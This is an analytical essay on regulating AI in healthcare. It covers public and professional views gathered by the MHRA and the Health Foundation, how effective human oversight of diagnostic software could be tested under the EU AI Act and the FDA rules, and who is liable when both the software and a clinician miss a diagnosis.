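In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on Great Britain's medical device rules, which the government plans to modernise. The Commission published its recommendations a year later. To inform its work, the MHRA invited anyone interested to answer questions between December 2025 and February 2026. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) summarises the 761 responses, which included 511 from individuals and 238 from organisations.

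HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the MHRA asked respondents whether the current framework was sufficient in each of five areas. The share who disagreed was 73% for ensuring safety and performance standards, 71% for transparency, 65% for monitoring devices after they go on sale, and 61% each for clinical evidence and data protection.

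Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages do not represent national opinion. The groups also disagreed sharply on some points. Among patients and the public, 77% thought the framework too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. The result on transparency is more robust because 54% of industry respondents also found the current rules insufficient, even though they would have to do much of the extra work.

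Respondents often asked for transparency and explainability together. Patients, members of the public and professionals wanted clear explanations of the software's outputs. One public body asked developers to publish plain-English statements of each product's intended use, data sources, performance and limitations. An academic researcher complained that suppliers did not provide the information needed to weigh a product's risks against its benefits.

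Those last two requests are for transparency, and a manufacturer could meet them without explaining individual outputs. The information may also be more useful to a hospital than such explanations, because the hospital can compare a published error rate with its own results but cannot easily check a heatmap. Healthcare professionals in the Commission's discussion groups asked for similar evidence. They were sceptical of accuracy figures from controlled tests and wanted to know how software performs in ordinary clinics, including with complicated patients.

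### What people mean by human oversight

Almost everyone who responded to the MHRA wanted to keep human oversight, but their descriptions of it differed. Patients and the public expected a clinician to check and validate clinical decisions that involve AI. Healthcare professionals were more concerned that colleagues would rely on the output instead of their own judgement. Industry respondents supported "human-in-the-loop" safeguards, a term broad enough that it could include both a careful second reading and a sign-off after 16 seconds.

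For some people, oversight also means being able to talk to someone. National Voices' *Good regulation for AI in healthcare* reports on focus groups with young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability, whom ordinary consultations often miss. Participants cared more about who would answer for harm than about technical explanations. They broadly supported AI in healthcare, provided it assisted professional judgement without replacing it and patients could speak to a professional when they needed to. A doctor who discusses the result with the patient would meet much of this need to talk, even if the discussion did not make the diagnosis more accurate.

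Respondents to the MHRA also wanted manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians to share responsibility. One public body warned against responsibility being "implicitly pushed onto frontline clinicians", a risk similar to the one described by the term "moral crumple zone". In the discussion groups, professionals said that less experienced staff may not feel safe challenging the software. A survey can reveal this concern more readily than an experiment in which participants work alone, without senior colleagues whose reactions they might fear.

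### When people would accept less oversight

The best evidence on this comes from a survey that the Health Foundation, a British charity, commissioned in 2025. It covered 8,000 members of the UK public and 2,027 staff of the National Health Service (NHS). Unlike the respondents to the call for evidence, the public sample matched the population on characteristics such as age, gender and ethnicity. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports that 54% of the public supported using AI for patient care, such as diagnosing illness, and 66% supported it for administration. Among staff, the figures were 80% and 86%.

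In an experiment within the survey, half of the public sample read that health care staff would check the AI's decisions in six situations, and the other half read that nobody was expected to check them. Support was markedly lower without the check, and it fell most for diagnosis and treatment. Even with a check, only 50% would be happy for AI to choose their medicine or treatment, and 35% would not.

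This shows that promising a check makes AI more acceptable. But respondents were not told how good the check would be, so a hospital could get the same support with a review that catches very few errors. This closely resembles Green's objection that ineffective oversight provides false reassurance.

The Health Foundation also asked people to choose which of two aims mattered more:

| Aim | Chose it | Alternative | Chose it |
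|---|---|---|---|
| A human checks the AI's outputs | 70% | People get test results as quickly as possible | 30% |
| There is a lot of evidence that the tools work | 72% | The tools are available quickly | 28% |
| The tools are as accurate as possible | 50% | Someone can explain why the tools produced their results | 50% |
| People always get health advice from a person | 55% | People can get health advice as quickly as possible | 45% |

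The even split between accuracy and explanation suggests that neither side of the philosophical argument about opaque software has majority public support, though it does not settle that argument. The split may also hide a good deal of indifference, since people had to choose even if they had no firm view. None of the choices specified the size of the trade-off. Someone who prefers a human check to a faster result might change their mind if the check added three weeks to the wait.

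NHS staff were much more confident in AI than the public. Half of staff agreed that AI is more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness and 26% disagreed, while 24% of the public agreed and 36% disagreed. These are opinions about AI in general, and its accuracy relative to a doctor's depends on the product and the task. But staff who believe that AI is more accurate may be less inclined to overrule it, and patients expect staff to check its diagnoses.

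*The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, Health Foundation, September 2026) combines polling with a public deliberation, because people may give different answers once they have had time to learn about a subject. In the deliberation, 78 people took part in three workshops, online and in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff (Ipsos, *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*).

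Accuracy was their highest priority. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time. They saw human oversight as most important for high-risk uses such as diagnosis, and would accept lighter rules for administrative tasks, but only if robust oversight remained in place for every use. They also wanted products to be monitored continuously once in use, and regulators to be able to step in if problems emerged. They valued speed as a way to reduce waiting times, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured.

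Software that clears normal mammograms without a radiologist would probably not qualify for the lighter rules, because reading a mammogram is diagnosis. Monitoring a whole screening site would meet the demand for continuous monitoring but not the wish for a clinician to check each decision.

The demands for accuracy and human oversight can also conflict. The clinician in the earlier example corrects 60% of the software's errors but overturns 1% of its correct outputs. If the software is 99% accurate, this clinician makes the final result less accurate. Someone who puts accuracy first should then prefer to leave the clinician out, unless the errors the clinician catches do much more harm than the ones the clinician introduces.

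Researchers would learn much more by asking people about real figures than by asking whether a human should check the AI's outputs. They could present the results of the German screening study, in which radiologists who read the mammograms tagged as normal recalled many women and found few cancers. They could then ask people whether they would keep that check, and what else they would want those radiologists to do with the time.

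## How effective oversight could be demonstrated and who answers for errors

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not specify what evidence would prove that a manufacturer has succeeded. Notified bodies will need to know this when they assess devices, and so will courts when both the software and the radiologist miss a patient's cancer.

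### Checklists and tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to assess oversight. One is a checklist, which an auditor uses to look for measures such as a stop button, adequate training and a record that overseers were warned about over-reliance. The other is an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly.

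A checklist is easy to use, and it is enough for some requirements, such as whether a stop button works. But a radiologist with 60 seconds for each scan could pass all three items. So could the physicians in the Pakistani trial, who had trained in judging a language model's output but still did worse when its advice was faulty. A longer checklist might not help much. Langer and colleagues note that the possible items are endless, from the overseer's specific skills to the maximum length of a session.

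Testing people directly costs more. According to Langer and colleagues, the studies require specialists in fields such as psychology, and results from one setting may not hold in another. It is also unclear whether a company should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding a test if the results are not clear enough. But a poor arrangement can tick every box, and its results would then look clear enough to skip the test. For a program that can miss cancers, it seems safer to require the test from the start and keep the checklist for features such as the stop button.

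They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept justifications a company thought of afterwards.

### A test for the chest X-ray program

Medical device manufacturers already test whether representative users can operate a finished product safely. A test of oversight would also include cases where the product's output is wrong. Suppose the manufacturer of the chest X-ray program recruits 20 doctors from hospitals that will use it, including juniors who read X-rays at night. Each doctor reads 100 X-rays with the program, at the pace the hospital expects, and can see the referral letter and earlier images. The program's output is wrong for 5 of the 100, about as often as in practice. These are real errors it made on past patients, whose diagnoses are known from later scans or biopsies. No two doctors read the same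 X-rays, so a few unusual images cannot decide the result.

The results might look like this:

| Program's output | Readings | Final report correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,900 | 1,862 |
| False mark | 50 | 45 |
| Missed finding | 50 | 15 |

The doctors corrected 60% of the errors and wrongly overturned 2% of the correct outputs, so accuracy rose from 95% to 96.1%. The 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points and would be wider if it accounted for differences between doctors.

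A manufacturer could call this a pass even though the doctors, who rejected 90% of the false marks, found only 30% of what the program had missed. Testing whether the program caused the doctors' misses would require a similar group of doctors to read the same X-rays without it. If the second group found 70% of what the program had missed, the program would be making its users much worse at catching its omissions.

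A sensible pass mark would therefore be that doctors using the program find what it misses about as often as doctors working alone. If both groups found 70% of these missed findings, ruling out a drop of more than 10 percentage points would take about 330 readings of such findings in each group. With 2.5 such findings in every 100 X-rays, each group would have to read about 13,200 X-rays. At a minute each, that is 220 hours, or 11 hours for each of 20 doctors. A small company would find this expensive, but the study would be small compared with a screening trial of more than 100,000 women.

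If the program were wrong in only 1% of cases, the same test would take five times as long, so the manufacturer would probably have to include more errors than doctors meet in practice. That could make the doctors more watchful than usual. Even at a realistic error rate, doctors who know they are being tested may take more care.

Nobody has yet set a pass mark. Langer and colleagues do not propose one and the Act does not contain one, so at present the manufacturer would have to choose its own and persuade the notified body to accept it. A harmonised standard could prescribe a method and perhaps a minimum result. Under Article 41, the Commission can also adopt its own specifications if suitable standards are not produced. A single percentage for all devices would make little sense, because the tolerable rate of wrongful overrides depends on how often the software is wrong and how much harm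 each kind of error causes. But a standard could require manufacturers to set the pass mark before the test and to report missed findings separately from false marks.

### Guidance and standards so far

The most practical official advice comes from Spain's AI supervision agency. AESIA (2025) recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether its users rely on it too much. The manufacturer builds the mode, and the hospital uses it before introducing the system and as training, and analyses how people respond. In one example, an insulin pump's software proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot the mistake, flag it and enter the right dose. The mode works only in test environments, because a planted error in normal use could harm a patient.

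The guide is not binding, and it does not say how many planted errors a doctor should catch. But it gives the hospital a role in dealing with automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier found that the Act explicitly assigns this task only to the manufacturer.

AESIA also wants the system to record what it proposed and what the person finally decided. A hospital could compare these records with later diagnoses to estimate how often its staff are right or wrong to override the system. This would measure oversight in ordinary work without planting errors, although missed cancers might take years to appear.

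AESIA is stricter than Article 14 on autonomy. It usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are very many. This is hard to reconcile with software that clears normal mammograms without human review. It could also lead reviewers to approve results hurriedly, which a forced-error test would expose.

Harmonised standards will matter more than national guides. Once the Commission has listed one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are behind schedule in writing them. In October 2025, they decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*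 (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the first listing, for a standard on quality management, on 19 October 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists separate standards on transparency and human oversight as still under development.

The draft on human oversight was open for public comment in Germany from August to October 2026. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes clauses on how quickly overseers must react, what happens when they are overloaded, and testing for automation bias. The material on automation bias, including testing, takes up less than a page, which is enough space to require testing but hardly enough for a study design with sample sizes. Remote biometric identification gets about two pages, which cover the competence of human reviewers and ways to keep them independent.

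A committee that set a pass mark would in effect be deciding how many missed cancers are acceptable, so it matters who sits on it and whether outsiders can follow its work. The European Ombudsman raised this concern with the European Commission in November (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission has not yet explained what effective oversight means. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on complying with the duties is to follow, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026). EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for finalizing the classification guidelines.

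Notified bodies will have to judge the manufacturers' evidence, and they may not be ready. Reviewers who can assess a sensitivity figure may not know when a study of readers contains too few errors to show anything. Without a final standard, two notified bodies could also reach opposite conclusions about the same study. Manufacturers choose their notified body, so they would have a reason to prefer the less demanding one. The postponement of the high-risk duties to August 2028 leaves some time to settle the method and train reviewers in it.

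### Independent review in American law

In the United States, the clinician's check helps to decide which software the FDA regulates at all. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. CITI Program, a training provider, lists the four conditions. To escape regulation as a device, software must:

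- not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from equipment that records signals;
- display, analyse or print medical information;
- support or advise a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
- let that professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The chest X-ray program is a device because it analyses images, and it would still be one even if its model were simple enough for a radiologist to follow line by line. The FDA therefore does not have to decide whether a heatmap counts as the basis for a diagnosis, which is probably fortunate because heatmaps have performed poorly in technical tests.

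Independent review matters for software that works from a patient's record. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the algorithm was built and validated. Developers could provide all of this for an opaque model, because it describes the system rather than any one output. Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) says that using AI does not by itself bring software under regulation, and that the FDA applies the same test to simple rules and generative models.

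A doctor can quite easily review the "basis" of a large language model's advice if the word means the medical evidence for that advice, but nobody can if it means whatever determined the output. For example, a model that recommends an antibiotic could cite the guideline and the patient's blood results, and the doctor could check both without knowing how the model works. Defining "basis" as medical evidence seems more workable, and it fits the evidence that explanations help most when they make an answer easier to verify. However, a language model misled by an old mistake in the notes can still present a plausible case for its answer.

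The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026 and, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), replaced that version about three weeks later. The revision makes urgency part of the test of whether a clinician can independently review the basis for the software's advice. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that a clinician may be unable to do so for a time-critical decision, though the FDA has not defined "time-critical". The agency will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. A sepsis alert would probably fail the test because of its urgency. A radiologist with 60 seconds for each routine scan has no more time for review than a clinician responding to that alert, but this hurry might not count because it comes from the schedule rather than the patient's condition.

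The FDA also used to expect software to offer a list of options, but the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the agency will no longer enforce its device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if a single recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA presumably preferred lists because it wanted to keep doctors thinking. There is some reason to doubt that this worked, since in the experiment with lists of possible diagnoses, the lists made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

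The main difficulty with the American test is that it depends on what the software is intended to enable, not on what doctors do with it. A manufacturer can meet it without testing whether doctors notice planted errors. In the experiments on language models, the physicians followed faulty advice even though they had the full case in front of them. If doctors rarely use their opportunity to review the software's advice, patients get neither an FDA assessment of the software nor a real check by the doctor. The AI Act is safer in this respect because it requires oversight in addition to an assessment of the device.

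### Staged authorisation in Britain

Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare proposes to learn more from software already in use. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the Commission's plan for staged authorisation, published on 10 September 2026, to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the manufacturer would get fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice. Monitoring would continue for as long as the product was in use.

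HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the early stages could take place with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. Manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and could face fines for breaking the rules. The Commission also questions the current system, in which many manufacturers place their own software in the lowest risk class without outside assessment.

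Staged authorisation would overcome a weakness of laboratory experiments, in which participants cannot harm anyone and have no queue of patients. But the best-prepared hospitals would go first, and their clinicians would know that the product was still being evaluated. So oversight could easily look better in those hospitals than in an understaffed one three years later.

Continuous monitoring could reveal a decline in oversight if it covered the clinicians as well as the software. Suppose radiologists override a program in 6% of cases in its first month and 2% a year later. The program may have improved, or the radiologists may have stopped checking its results. The hospital could not tell which from the override rate alone, so it would need to compare the radiologists' decisions with later diagnoses or test the radiologists on cases with planted errors.

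The Commission also wants the MHRA to advise manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people actually use a device, when they design and test it. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, strongly welcomes this in *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*. The guidance would be a good place to require a test with planted errors. The government and the MHRA have promised a formal response to the recommendations but have not given a date.

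### Who answers for a missed nodule

Suppose the chest X-ray program misses a nodule, the radiologist misses it too, and 18 months later the patient learns they have advanced lung cancer. In most European countries, the patient could claim against the radiologist or hospital for negligence, against the manufacturer for a defective product, or against both.

A clinician's duty of care is broadly to act as a reasonably competent colleague would in the same situation, though the details differ between countries. Because decision support leaves the decision to the radiologist, following the software is not in itself a defence. A missed nodule is not necessarily negligence either, since competent radiologists miss some. As software becomes very accurate, radiologists could find it harder to defend dismissing a correct warning than following a wrong one.

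The hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of the staff it employs. It can also be at fault itself, for example if it allowed only 60 seconds for each scan or ignored the manufacturer's instructions. Once the hospital's duties under Article 26 of the AI Act apply, breaching them could help a patient prove that the hospital itself was at fault. National law governs both kinds of claim.

The EU has harmonised the rules for claims against manufacturers. Member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product. The patient must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

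One missed nodule does not prove a defect. If the instructions list a miss rate of one nodule in ten, a miss is part of the program's normal performance. The patient has a better case if the program misses more than the manufacturer stated, or if the instructions left out a known weakness in detecting nodules behind the heart. The screen design could also be a defect if it encourages doctors to skip unmarked areas, because the directive takes foreseeable use into account. But if the program performed as described and the radiologist was reasonably careful, the patient may have no successful claim against anyone, except in countries that compensate such injuries without proof of fault.

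The directive makes some of this easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required to, or if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. Article 14 of the AI Act would probably count as such a requirement once it applies. If technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult, a court must also presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. Opaque models are an obvious candidate for this rule. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

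The causal link could still be very hard to prove, because the radiologist might have missed the nodule even without the software. Readers in the British eye-tracking experiment found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they read without its prompts, and 39% when they read with them. If doctors reading chest X-rays did the same, they would miss 61 of every 100 such cancers with the software, and would have found 32 of those 61 without it. The chance that the software caused a particular miss would then be about 52%. If a patient had to prove that the software more likely than not caused the miss, the outcome could depend on a margin of about two percentage points, estimated from an experiment with ten readers.

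If a defect contributed to the injury, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error. It may recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. Under the directive, someone who develops a product for their own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a hospital that trained its own sepsis model might face this kind of claim even though the AI Act's oversight rules do not cover the model.

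### The liability sink

In 2024 Tom Lawton, a British doctor, and colleagues warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI, absorbing legal responsibility for its errors as a heat sink absorbs heat. The idea resembles Elish's moral crumple zone but covers legal liability as well as blame. The radiologist's name is on the report, and lawyers know how to argue a negligence claim. A claim about defective software may need experts to examine a model that nobody can readily explain. Patients can therefore easily end up bringing claims against the clinician or hospital, even if the manufacturer had more control over what went wrong. The new directive makes it easier to claim against the manufacturer, but patients can still choose to claim against the hospital, and the directive does not apply in Great Britain.

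People who answered the MHRA's call for evidence disagreed about whether liability should fall on the professional who uses the software, the hospital or the manufacturer. One healthcare professional wanted it to follow "control, reasonable reliance, and the adequacy of organisational and technical safeguards". Members of the National AI Commission agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to using AI in healthcare, according to the minutes of one of their meetings.

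The British Commission proposes sharing responsibility. HTN reports that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers would set out the risk controls each must maintain, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden once the software is in use. The health department would also work with other organisations to ensure that patients can get redress for substandard care. A patient who is not a party to such a contract still needs someone to claim against, even if the contract divides the cost between the manufacturer and the hospital.

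There is also a good case for keeping clinicians professionally responsible. Healthcare professionals themselves stressed to the MHRA that clinical accountability should stay. A clinician can order another scan or talk to the patient, which a manufacturer cannot do. Liability also gives clinicians more reason to look for errors, because it raises the benefit to them of catching one and so makes a longer check worthwhile.

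This effect is probably small when the software is reliable. The radiologist in the earlier example would spend at most 6 seconds checking an output with a 1% chance of being wrong. If the fear of a lawsuit doubled the value of catching an error, the limit would rise to 12 seconds. Fear can also make oversight worse, since a clinician who expects more trouble for overriding the software than for following it will let more of its errors stand.

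It seems fairest for each party to answer for what it controls. The radiologist would be responsible for reading carefully in the time available, the hospital for providing enough time, and the manufacturer for the screen design and the error rates it states. A purely nominal check should not transfer responsibility to the person who signs.

A test with planted errors would help courts decide who is responsible for a mistake. If 14 of 20 representative doctors had accepted the same kind of wrong output in the manufacturer's own study, it would be hard to call a radiologist negligent for accepting it too, and just as hard for the manufacturer to claim that it had relied on radiologists to catch the error. Because a court can order the manufacturer to disclose such a study, a cautious company might prefer not to run one. This is a strong reason for the European standard to make the test compulsory.
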